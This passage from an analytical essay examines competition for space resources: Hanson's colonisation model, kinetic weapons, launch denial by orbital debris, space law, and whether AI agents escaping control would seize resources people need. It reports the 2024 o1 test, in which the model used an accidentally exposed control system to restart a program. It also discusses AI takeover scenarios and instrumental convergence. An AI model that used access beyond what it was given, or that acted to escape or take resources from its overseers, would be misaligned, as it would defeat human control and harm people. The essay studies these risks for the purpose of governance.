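Sandberg's groups choose their strategies, whereas the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked which strategies would remain after many generations of such choices. In his model, colonists send out "seeds" that settle at stars or other rich sites, grow, and send out more seeds. The first to arrive at a site owns it. Colonists differ in what they want, and no authority can make those at the edge of settlement behave alike.

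The number of a colony's seeds that survive is

G = R/(C · A),

where R is what the colony has built up, C is the cost of each seed and A is the number that have to leave for one to arrive. The frontier then moves at the greatest average speed for which G is at least 1. If a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and ten of them would survive, it has some to spare. It could launch sooner or send its seeds farther until only one survived, and its descendants would pull ahead. After enough generations, only colonists who make this trade are left at the front.

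In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson describes frontier colonists who devote almost no resources to luxuries, use up each site as fast as they can and ignore what happens to it after they leave. This behavior could emerge even if nobody started out greedy, because colonists who set aside energy for a park or a favorite species would fall slightly behind each time and eventually disappear from the frontier. Hanson gives his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

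The 1998 model also implies that colonists should not leave the solar system in earnest until growth there begins to slow, provided that the risk of losing a seed stays roughly constant per light year. While growth is fast, they gain more by staying and building. The most intense competition for the Sun's energy would therefore come before they leave, when people would still be living in the solar system.

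Hanson's mechanism works only if colonists differ from one another but pass their own aims on to their descendants, and if the race lasts for many generations. AI agents could pass on their aims by copying their goals exactly, but if they all copied the same goals, selection would have no variation to act on. The model holds technology fixed. It also leaves out property rights and most forms of cooperation, which Hanson lists as topics for later work.

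He also describes a period when a central authority could prevent such a race. While the economy near Earth is growing or inventing quickly, the authority can send later, better-funded and better-equipped ships to overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth there slows and enough varied colonists are moving away fast enough, the authority can no longer catch them.

Sandberg doubts that a race would waste much, because a small region around the start contains enough material to power probes to the highest useful speed. In his model, however, probes cross huge distances in few generations, while in Hanson's they stop often and compete at every stop. Which model fits better depends on how far a probe can fly before it fails, which nobody knows. But Sandberg warns that settlers who leave without agreed rules could waste resources in conflicts, because nobody can coordinate them afterwards.

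### Whether distance favours defence

Distance gives a defender more warning of an attack. In the discussion of the forum post *why a mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, one participant argues that people would see an attacking fleet days or even months before it arrived, so striking first would bring no advantage. This argument is based on present-day technology. It also applies better to Mars than to satellites in low Earth orbit, which a missile can reach in minutes.

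A distant attacker also has to aim with old information. Someone firing a laser at a ship 100 light years away sees it as it was a century ago, and the beam takes another century to arrive. If the ship changes course at random, it will be somewhere else by then. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) applies this to a ship travelling so close to the speed of light that, after a year's flight, its signals reach an observer only 0.15 seconds before it does. Nobody could shoot it without predicting its path, though an enemy could still scatter debris across its route.

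A defender can use the energy, factories and repair material around it, while an invader has to bring everything and slow down where the defender can see it. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would require. Conquest is even less attractive if defenders adopt the scorched-earth strategy Sandberg describes. An essay in The Space Review argues that defence has the advantage in space, based on Carl von Clausewitz's principle that defence is the stronger form of war. However, Clausewitz wrote about armies on land in the early nineteenth century, and satellites have no hills or fortresses to shelter behind.

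One online estimate gives the defender of a star an energy advantage of five to one, or perhaps 20 to one. Both ratios are guesses, not based on any calculation.

Most of these arguments concern capturing resources. Destroying them is easier, as Hanson concedes when he says that long-distance weapons might not take too many resources to build. Korhonen (2013) calculates in *MAD with aliens* that one tonne of spacecraft at 0.1c has as much kinetic energy as 107 million tonnes of TNT would release, about twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. At 0.5c, the equivalent is 3.3 billion tonnes, half the estimated yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. Any ship fast enough to reach another star in decades could therefore also be used as a weapon. Korhonen roughly estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect a large fusion-powered probe approaching at 0.12c only 12 to 24 hours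 before impact.

Defenders could deflect a projectile instead of absorbing all that energy. A one-tonne projectile travelling at 0.1c would miss Earth if they gave it a sideways speed of about 1.3 kilometres per second when it was as far away as the Sun. That sideways motion would have only about one 500-millionth of the projectile's energy. But defenders would have to see the projectile in time and have a powerful laser or interceptor ready, and a projectile with its own engine could steer back on course.

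Attackers inside the solar system could use slower weapons, such as asteroids. A rocky asteroid one kilometre across that struck Earth at 20 kilometres per second would release about ten times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal. Anyone able to move such asteroids for mining could also steer one toward Earth. Astronomers would probably have months or years to notice, but deflecting it would require a spacecraft that could reach it.

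An attack of this kind would destroy much of what an attacker seeking resources would want, so fear is a more likely motive than greed. Korhonen argues that fear is also a poor reason to attack, because an attacker could never be sure of destroying every ship and colony that might retaliate. Flight times of decades would make deterrence calmer than in the Cold War, since nobody would have to keep weapons ready to launch within minutes. He assumes that attackers weigh risks and care about survival, and he excludes attacks caused by ideology, carelessness or accident.

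His civilisations also live around different stars, whereas people and AI systems would start on the same planet. People are unusually exposed to distant weapons because nearly all of them live on one body with a predictable orbit. Machines can spread out sooner because they travel more cheaply, and an AI industry scattered among the asteroids would be much harder to destroy than a city. At first, however, people have the advantage: as long as AI systems depend on power stations, chip factories and launch pads on Earth, people can reach all of these sites within a day.

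## Whether an early lead in space becomes permanent

An industry that starts early in space keeps a constant lead if its rivals grow at the same rate, but those rivals can still claim resources it has not reached. The lead becomes permanent if the leader grows faster because it is larger, or if it claims nearly everything before rivals arrive. Tom Davidson considers both possibilities in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing over 99% of world output without attacking anyone, and sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. He calls his conclusions speculative.

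### When the larger economy pulls away

Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, so if the American and British economies grew at the same rate, the American one would stay about eight times as large. Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. An economy could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, so it would grow faster as it got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect this acceleration, and the bottlenecks that Jones describes could prevent it.

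In his illustration, each country's output follows

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that a leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40, that they neither trade nor copy each other, and that k is 0.001. The leader then grows by 6% a year at first and the rest by 4%.

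| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output after 16.7 years, so it has to fail before then. Until it does, the rest of the world follows the leader's path 8.3 years behind, reaching the leader's starting output of 60 units after 8.3 years. The leader's eventual advantage in size depends on how fast growth becomes before its rate levels off. If both sides level off at one doubling a year, the leader ends up about 320 times as large as the rest of the world. If they level off at one doubling every three years, it ends up only seven times as large, with 87% of output.

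### What could hold a leader back

Trade changes the calculation, because countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading while the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading without being outgrown. Davidson finds it plausible that a leader could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but if US output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would reach 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

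No country makes everything it needs, however. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, already knows before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson isn't convinced that this would stop a determined leader. If everyone's output fell by two-thirds, a country that had more than half would still have more than half, and it might accept a short period of slower growth to gain dominance. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one. But his calculation assumes that everyone loses the same share of output. If a leader with 60% of the world's output lost two-thirds of it and the rest of the world lost only half, the two sides would produce the same amount.

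Davidson takes technological diffusion most seriously, meaning the spread of a technology from its developers to others who copy or buy it. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States for decades. He notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of a model they pay to use, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

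AI might speed up this spread. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build better robots, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. The robots would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. He thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power with the help of obedient AI systems, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

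Members of a bloc that excluded others might also worry about being excluded next. If 51 of 100 equal economies outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would deter a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying it, and he is unsure whether it would make that effort. Britain's history supports his doubt, since Britain once banned skilled workers and many machines from leaving the country, yet the United States and Germany overtook its industry before the First World War. But British industry took decades to double, which gave followers far more time to copy it than they would have if industry doubled every year.

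### Turning a temporary lead into a lasting share

Even a leader that outgrew everyone else might not stay ahead, because its technology would stop improving once it reached the limits of what is possible, and followers could then catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could still stay ahead by claiming resources that nobody yet owns, above all the sunlight that misses Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the solar system's energy and keep that share after others had matched its technology.

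*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, compares an early lead in space with that of Russia, which enlarged its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and is still powerful largely because of that territory. But Spain, which took much of the Americas with a similar advantage, had lost almost all its mainland colonies there by the late 1820s, after the settlers turned against it. Distance may also make a claim in space hard to keep if the machines or people there stop obeying its owner.

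Davidson leaves open whether a party with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the solar system. If everyone starts at once and grows at the same rate, the party takes 60%, and expansion makes that share permanent. To take 90%, it has to raise its ratio to the others from 1.5 to 1 to 9 to 1, which takes about 2.6 doublings. If its industry doubles once a year, it has to start about two years and seven months before the others. It would need a lead of about 21 months if its industry doubled every eight months, and almost eight years if it doubled every three years.

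A head start of two or three years is plausible, since SpaceX is already well ahead of its competitors in launch. But for the lead to become permanent, rivals would also have to fail both to copy the leader's machines and to stop it by force. They would have strong reasons to try, because they could expect the leader to dominate them afterwards. Davidson suggests that a leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. Whether such a promise could hold while power is shifting is a bargaining problem.

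### Earth, the Sun and other stars

A post on an online forum divides the contest into three stages. On Earth, one party could gain lasting control through the most powerful AI or through self-replicating machines. If nobody did, a party could take the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm. If several parties ended up sharing the Sun, the contest would move to other stars. The post estimates that events on Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term outcome, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and the race to other stars almost nothing, because whoever controls the Sun can stop others from leaving and can launch faster ships. These percentages are one person's guesses, unsupported by any calculation.

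The author argues that a builder could hide a swarm in its early years by passing it off as an asteroid-mining business whose solar panels power its mines. Thin panels would also be nearly invisible from Earth when edge-on. The author gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and then only briefly. Even that looks generous. Seen from the asteroid belt, Earth is always within about 30 degrees of the Sun, so a panel facing the Sun would never be edge-on to Earth, and astronomers already track kilometre-sized asteroids at that distance.

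The post also claims that rivals may be unable to share the Sun peacefully, because anyone can build collectors closer in and shade the others. This would start a race towards the Sun that ended only when the hardware became too hot. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, a swarm needs only a hundredth of the area to catch all the light, but a plain dark panel would reach about 770 °C. Shading a particular rival would also be hard, because a collector closer to the Sun orbits faster and soon moves out of line. Only a nearly complete inner swarm could keep a rival shaded, and its owner would already control the Sun's energy. Shading is therefore more a danger to people on Earth, who would also lose their sunlight, than a way to turn a small lead into a large one.

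Several commenters doubted that the contest would get as far as the Sun. One argued that anyone able to build a self-replicating industry in space could also build one on Earth. Everyone with the technology would rush to expand there, because waiting a year would be like a country today deciding not to grow for a century. Another thought that Earth had enough room for growth to decide the contest. The worked example above supports this if energy use rises with output and growth levels off at one doubling a year, because the leader would then have about 99% of output by the time waste heat warmed Earth by 3 °C.

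The author replied that a weaker party could devote all its resources to space instead, perhaps building on an existing mining business while its rivals were busy with each other. Another commenter doubted that anyone could do this soon and in secret. The commenter compared going from today's plans to a self-replicating industry in deep space with going from a medieval blacksmith to a modern battery factory, and said that doing it quickly would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme.

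The commenters have the stronger case on technology, since engineers would almost certainly test such machines on Earth or the Moon, where others would see them. Their argument is weaker on politics. Disputes over data centres show that voters and governors can stop new industry where people live, so a leader might reach a political limit on Earth long before waste heat became a problem. It would then have good reason to expand in space, where there are no residents to object.

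### Blocking others from leaving Earth

A party with a small head start could make it last by stopping everyone else's launches. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse examines whether anyone could do this by filling low Earth orbit with debris. He calculates the expected number of fatal collisions during a launch as

E = nσvT.

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-sectional area, v is the fragments' speed relative to the rocket, and T is the time the rocket spends among them. The chance of getting through is exp(−E). A rocket on its way out crosses the most crowded band in about eight minutes, whereas a satellite in that band stays for years. Moorhouse estimates that at today's level of debris, only one launch in two million would end in a fatal collision.

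Accidental collisions alone would probably not stop spacecraft from leaving Earth. For a severe Kessler cascade, with 50 times as much mass in orbit as in his basic case, Moorhouse gets E = 0.25. About 78% of launches would still succeed, so an operator would need 28% more launches to get the same number through. But low orbits could become useless for satellites, and governments would lose much of their ability to detect missile launches and check that others were keeping arms agreements.

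Someone trying to block the way out would do best to release grains about a millimetre across. At E = 10, an operator would have to launch about 15,000 rockets to have an even chance of getting one through. By Moorhouse's formula, reaching E = 10 takes about 58,000 tonnes of grains. (He gives 6,000, but his conversion from kilograms to tonnes is out by a factor of ten.) At the $200 per kilogram that Google expects by around 2035, launching this much would cost about $12 billion and take nearly 400 Starship flights of 150 tonnes each. Moorhouse's assumptions are close to the worst case for operators, and he expects the real amount would be 10 to 1,000 times larger. Operators could also fit shields like those on the International Space Station, where a thin outer sheet shatters small fragments before they reach the hull.

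Nobody could launch hundreds of rockets full of sand in secret, and other countries could attack the launch sites or hurry their own ships out before the barrier was complete. A base on the Moon would be harder to attack, and lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes only about 2.8 megajoules, compared with 32 to reach low orbit from the ground. But Moorhouse calculates that material slowed by repeated passes through the upper atmosphere would take three to six months to settle into low orbit, and he expects most loose sand to be lost on the way. He is somewhat more worried about a party that first builds a self-sufficient base beyond Earth and then launches debris from the ground to stop others from following.

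Debris may not be the best way to block a rival's access to space. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* notes that militaries probably already study how to stop missiles while their engines are still burning, and the same capability could be used to stop rockets. Stopping a rival's rockets would amount to an act of war, so its success would depend on the response. RAND, an American research institute, likewise advises military planners that the advantage of moving first in space depends on the type of move, its duration, its aims and how an adversary perceives it.

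### How the arguments apply to AI agents

Davidson and Moorhouse, like the forum post, focus mostly on countries and companies. The arguments about compounding growth and unclaimed energy depend only on machines being able to replicate, so they would also apply to an AI agent with its own aims. The arguments about starting position would not, because a country can begin with a quarter of the world's output, while an AI agent today owns nothing.

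The closest comparison is a scenario in an appendix by Davidson, in which a company with a monopoly on advanced AI acquires $1 trillion worth of factories and machines while everyone else has $400 trillion. If the company's equipment doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled once a year, it would be worth only $1.7 trillion by then, and a competitor might already have equally good AI. Davidson at first doubted that equipment would double monthly soon after AI matched human workers. He later thought it more plausible, because AI systems that had improved their own software would be more capable than the ones he had first considered.

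An AI agent could avoid the slow start by taking over an industry that a company or country had already built. It would gain the owner's lead along with the machines. Having one company own nearly everything in the solar system therefore also increases the danger if that company's agents stop obeying it.

Some of the obstacles a country faces in keeping a lead would be weaker for AI agents. Companies in one country compete to sell their technology abroad, but copies of an agent that share the same goals would not compete this way. They would also have less reason to fear that half of them would later exclude the rest. People could still capture and study the agents' machines, as they would a foreign competitor's, so some of the technology would still spread.

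### Who may own what in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which every major space power has joined, forbids national appropriation of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. It makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those companies. A state therefore can't acquire an asteroid by landing on it or by sending a company to do so. But the treaty has no explicit rule on whether someone can own material they remove, and states disagree about this.

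The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 allows American citizens and companies to own and sell the resources they extract, but rules out any American claim to a celestial body. Luxembourg passed a law on space resources in 2017. An American executive order of April 2020 rejected the view that space is a global commons (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026, *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*). In October 2020, the United States and its partners announced the Artemis Accords, which state that extraction is compatible with the Outer Space Treaty.

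The Artemis Accords are political commitments and are not legally binding. They provide for temporary safety zones, where operators are to notify one another and coordinate to avoid interference. Near the lunar south pole, where few ridges have both long hours of sunlight and ice close by, a safety zone could give the first arrival many of the benefits of owning the site, even though the zone is not property.

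The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon and the solar system's other bodies, apart from Earth, to be the common heritage of mankind, and forbids anyone to own their resources before they are extracted. Once extraction is about to become feasible, its parties promise to set up an international system for managing these resources. Fewer than 20 states belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

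None of these rules gives anyone title to sunlight or to an orbit. SpaceX's permit lets it use certain radio frequencies from a band of altitudes but doesn't give it ownership of that band, though few operators would want to fly another million satellites among SpaceX's million. The forum post points out that every step towards a Dyson swarm has a precedent. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already runs on sunlight close to the Sun, and Japanese and American probes have brought pieces of asteroids back to Earth with little objection. A lawyer could reply that a swarm that left no light for others would amount to appropriation by use. No court has ruled on that, and by the time the question became urgent, the swarm's owner might be powerful enough to ignore a ruling.

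Negotiators at the United Nations are working on the narrower question of extraction. Riordan and colleagues recount that some delegations opposed setting up a working group because they thought existing law was sufficient and feared that new rules would hold back innovation. The group was formed in 2021, and its first proposals appeared in the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). According to the Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025), states broadly agreed on peaceful use and on the ban on appropriation. They had not agreed whether extraction counts as appropriation when the advocacy group Space Renaissance International commented on a new draft in October 2025, in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

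Another disputed passage, in a draft from UNOOSA, the UN's office for space affairs, would make clear that the principles create no binding rights or obligations. The group planned up to six further meetings from 24 September 2026 and aims for consensus by 2027, according to the record of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026). If the group succeeds, a leading state could therefore still legally ignore its recommendations, although a state that did so would find it harder to claim that it had done nothing wrong.

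AI systems cannot own space resources under any of these rules. The treaties bind states, and national laws give rights to people and companies, so an AI system that mined an asteroid would not own the metal. If an American company lost control of its machines, the United States would still have a duty to supervise the company but might be unable to stop the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility of property rights for AI systems that deserve moral consideration, partly because these systems could then pursue their goals without force or deception. It also warns that some rights could make a gradual takeover easier.

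### Limits agreed in advance

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to agree on limits before anyone has a decisive lead. The options in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* include a ban on owning or using resources in space, a requirement for UN approval, and informal norms. A limit could be temporary or apply only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. They also propose requiring a high degree of international consensus for missions beyond the solar system. They expect a clear rule to help mainly because an obvious violation would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could.

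Conditional limits are attractive because states give up almost nothing now, and they may accept limits more readily while none knows who will lead. But a trigger set at 1% of the size of Earth's economy would leave little time to act. If space industry doubled every year while Earth's economy stood still, it would grow from 1% to the same size in under seven years, or in under seven months if it doubled every month. If the UN working group meets its target, it will have taken about six years to agree on non-binding principles. Governments would therefore have to agree on the limit and its enforcement well before the trigger is reached.

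The size of the space economy would be a poor trigger for limits on a race for resources, because that economy consists mostly of satellites that serve people on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention limiting the number of objects sent into orbit, but a launch limit would miss an industry that grew from a single rocket load, as in the plan by Metzger and colleagues. The mass of machinery made in space would be a better measure, though checking it would require inspections. The states that most need to accept a limit can also stay out, as the Moon Agreement shows. If either the United States or China refused a limit, those who obeyed it would be at a disadvantage to those who didn't.

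The Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at the University of Cambridge, is more concerned with space companies, which it compares to the chartered companies that once governed colonies. It warns that governments tend to step in only after a scandal or financial crisis. It recommends that the United States use its space contracts to set conditions on competition and access to data, and keep alternative launch capacity so that its dependence on one provider does not become irreversible. It also wants public representatives on the boards of companies that manage critical infrastructure.

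England's East India Company received its charter in 1600, and the British government took over its rule of India only in 1858, after a rebellion. Governments could be just as slow to act against space firms. But the East India Company ruled and taxed millions of people, while space firms still earn money from customers on Earth and need licences to launch. The recommendations rely on this dependence on Earth, so they would become less effective once an industry in space could make its own parts. Until then, alternative launch capacity would probably help most, because it would stop one company from deciding who reaches space. Public board members could restrain a company's owners, but not an AI agent that had stopped obeying the company.

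## Whether AI systems would want what humans need

A company buys land, power and rocket flights because it expects to profit from them. An AI agent that had stopped obeying its owner might have no use for profit. Whether it took sunlight or farmland that people need would then depend on its own goals, which nobody can predict with confidence. Some researchers expect that it would compete with people because almost every goal requires energy and matter.

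### Why different goals could lead to the same resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument early and in detail. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless their designers counteract them, and lists acquiring resources as one. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play once it is turned off, so it has a reason to resist. Extra computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to break into them. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and nothing in its goal of playing chess makes it care whom it hurts in getting them.

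*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might get what others own. It also predicts that such systems will develop solar and fusion energy, which could make some resources less scarce for everyone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the argument instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) combines it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A superintelligence might therefore care only about calculating the digits of pi and still want a planet's worth of computers. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because an agent can pursue a means without feeling any urge to, as most people do when they file their tax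 returns.

He also explains why an agent might never have enough resources. With mature technology, it could turn energy and matter into faster computers, backup copies or defences. Once it had built one successful self-replicating probe, reaching each further star would take very little extra effort. Even an agent that cared only about one small place could use distant resources to protect it.

But Bostrom is describing a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He accepts that an agent without easy ways to get resources may find them not worth the effort, and that other powerful agents complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands. The first agents to escape human control would probably be in this weaker position, because they would still depend on human-run industry.

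### A formal model of an indifferent agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Soares later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Their model divides the world into n regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use resources and others produce them. The agent cares only about the final state of the world, which it judges by adding up its values for the separate regions:

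U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is how much the agent values that state. The agent picks the sequence of actions with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible final states equally.

Suppose people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that returns at least the resources it uses, such as building solar panels that produce more energy than they took to make. If the human region offers a cheap lunch, and the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the human region. This is because adding the cheap lunch to any strategy that leaves the region alone would improve the agent's results elsewhere without losing anything it values in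 the region, so the original strategy wasn't optimal.

A further theorem covers agents that care a little. Let Δ be the difference, by the agent's own values, between the best and worst things that could happen to the human region, and let G be what the agent could gain elsewhere with that region's resources. The agent is certain to take some of them if

G > Δ.

If Δ is larger, the theorem does not settle what the agent will do.

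The paper's example is a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent gains one unit of energy by scrambling a bit, uses one unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and wants as many 1s as possible outside the human region. Suppose both regions have four bits and the agent's are all 0. If it leaves the human region alone, it has to scramble two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s. If it scrambles the four human bits instead, it gains enough energy to turn all four of its own bits into 1s. Making the agent also value 1s in the human region doesn't help much, because it will then rearrange that region to suit itself, regardless of the pattern the people there preferred.

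The theorems prove less than this example suggests. By their definition, an agent takes resources even if it only puts a single solar panel in an empty desert or earns something by trade. The agent in the example strips the human region because it loses nothing by scrambling a bit there and nobody fights back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and outside the world it acts on, and that the model can include other agents only on the assumption that the agent can predict them. The model therefore can't show how people might resist or bargain.

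The claim that AI systems would leave Earth alone because space has more to offer is incomplete. More energy elsewhere gives an agent a reason to go there, but it could still use Earth's resources as well. The claim also has to show that the agent would lose more by taking Earth's resources than it would gain. This could well be true for a while, because a robot working on Earth can't also be working on Mercury, but it becomes less likely as the number of robots grows.

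Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Earth's resources would be worth taking for an AI system. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that its plants and other organisms hold about 100 million joules of chemical energy. Over all the world's land, this stored energy totals roughly 15,000 EJ, or 24 years of present human energy use. It might be a valuable source of fuel for a young industry. However, the Sun emits the same amount in about 40 millionths of a second, so an agent that already controlled much of the Sun's output would gain almost nothing from burning forests.

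### Goals that need little, and goals with deadlines

Bostrom argues that even an agent with a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as checking had no relevant downside and nothing else was worth more to it. But if each check halved the remaining doubt and had a downside equal to a millionth of the value the agent placed on the finished job, it would stop after about 20 checks. A slight preference for using less could therefore restrain such an agent, provided the preference survived training and covered everything the agent might use.

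In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice", or carry out any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares object that building a second, far more ambitious agent could count as good enough. It could, but so could countless harmless plans, and the objection doesn't explain why the agent would choose the dangerous one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on the book, doubts that companies would be content with easygoing systems. In MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he argues that AI companies want systems that can cure cancer, and that training a system on ever harder problems makes it more tenacious. If one company stopped at a lazy AI, he adds, others would carry on. This is a good reason to expect persistent agents, but weaker evidence that they would want unlimited resources, because customers also pay for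 agents that stay within a budget and don't break into other people's computers.

Deadlines limit what an agent can use. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources would only delay the delivery. An agent with a year to finish its work likewise has no use for metal on Mercury, which would take too long to mine. But a deadline protects distant resources better than nearby ones. The same agent might have an urgent use for a nearby data centre, or for the power that supplies a town.

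### Whether resources are worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects more broadly that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because of the time it takes and the risk of failure. So an argument that resources would be useful to an AI agent doesn't show that the agent would pursue them.

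Gallow asks what rationality alone implies about an agent whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. If the agent faces a single decision with no later choices, it is as likely to prefer the first of any two options as the second, even if one is seizing a power station. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, provided that the agent can also care about how an outcome comes about. When Gallow allows for uncertainty and later decisions, the agent tends to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources and concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

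The bias towards having more choices later is closer to resource-seeking than this conclusion suggests. Gallow says that the two can overlap in particular decisions. Energy and matter are among the most versatile resources an agent could have. A critic on an online forum objected that the single-decision results are irrelevant, since people and machines collect resources to use in later decisions.

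Random desires are also a poor guide to the systems that companies build. Nobody would train an AI to have most of the desires in Gallow's model, such as wanting a certain pebble to stay where it is. Developers train AI systems to write software, run businesses and do research, and extra computing power helps with all of these. Gallow grants the random choice of desires for the sake of argument, because Bostrom's case relies on knowing nothing about what the agent wants. If people do know something about its desires, both the case for expecting catastrophe and the case against it have to start from how developers train AI.

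In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between Bostrom's and Gallow's. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but often predicts little. Without knowing an agent's goals, one cannot always tell which of two options gives it more power. For example, a copper mine and a fleet of satellites are useful for different things, and neither clearly gives its owner more power. The prediction becomes more reliable when one option offers nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal.

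Tarsney also notes that earlier theorems, including those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings. Thorstad criticises them more severely in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that they do not strongly support fears of catastrophe.

Bostrom and Tarsney therefore agree, for different reasons, that instrumental convergence is a weak guide to what a limited agent will do and a better guide to what an agent that could take nearly everything will do. Agents could behave well for years while taking resources was difficult and risky, but we could infer little from that record about what they would do once it became easy and safe.

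### What one early case shows

Yudkowsky's essay describes an incident from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in 2024. Testers asked the model to break into a program on another machine, but a fault in the test prevented the program from starting. The model searched the network and found a control system the testers had left open by mistake. It used that system to start a new copy of the program, with an added instruction that revealed the answer.

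The model thus used computing resources that the testers had not meant to give it, because those resources helped it complete its task. This fits Omohundro's argument. But the testers had told the model to break into a computer, and it started one short program that directly served that task. It did not stockpile computing power or try to keep control of the machine, and OpenAI reported that its test system had remained secure.

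OpenAI published the case because it was noteworthy, so it can't show how often similar cases occur. A better experiment would give many agents ordinary tasks and the chance to take more computing power than they needed, then compare how often they took it with and without instructions not to. The experiment would still cover only agents that people can still switch off.

### Whether machines would settle elsewhere

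AI systems could also compete with people without wanting resources. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of single-celled Paramecium in one flask with the same food, and one of them died out. This is an example of competitive exclusion, the rule that two species can't coexist indefinitely on the same limiting resource. In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi applies the rule to AI. Developers copy the models that perform well and discard the others, which is a form of selection, and selection works even on things that have no aims. People now do most of the selecting and favour systems useful to them, but Bardi argues that this is changing as AI systems increasingly evaluate and train one another.

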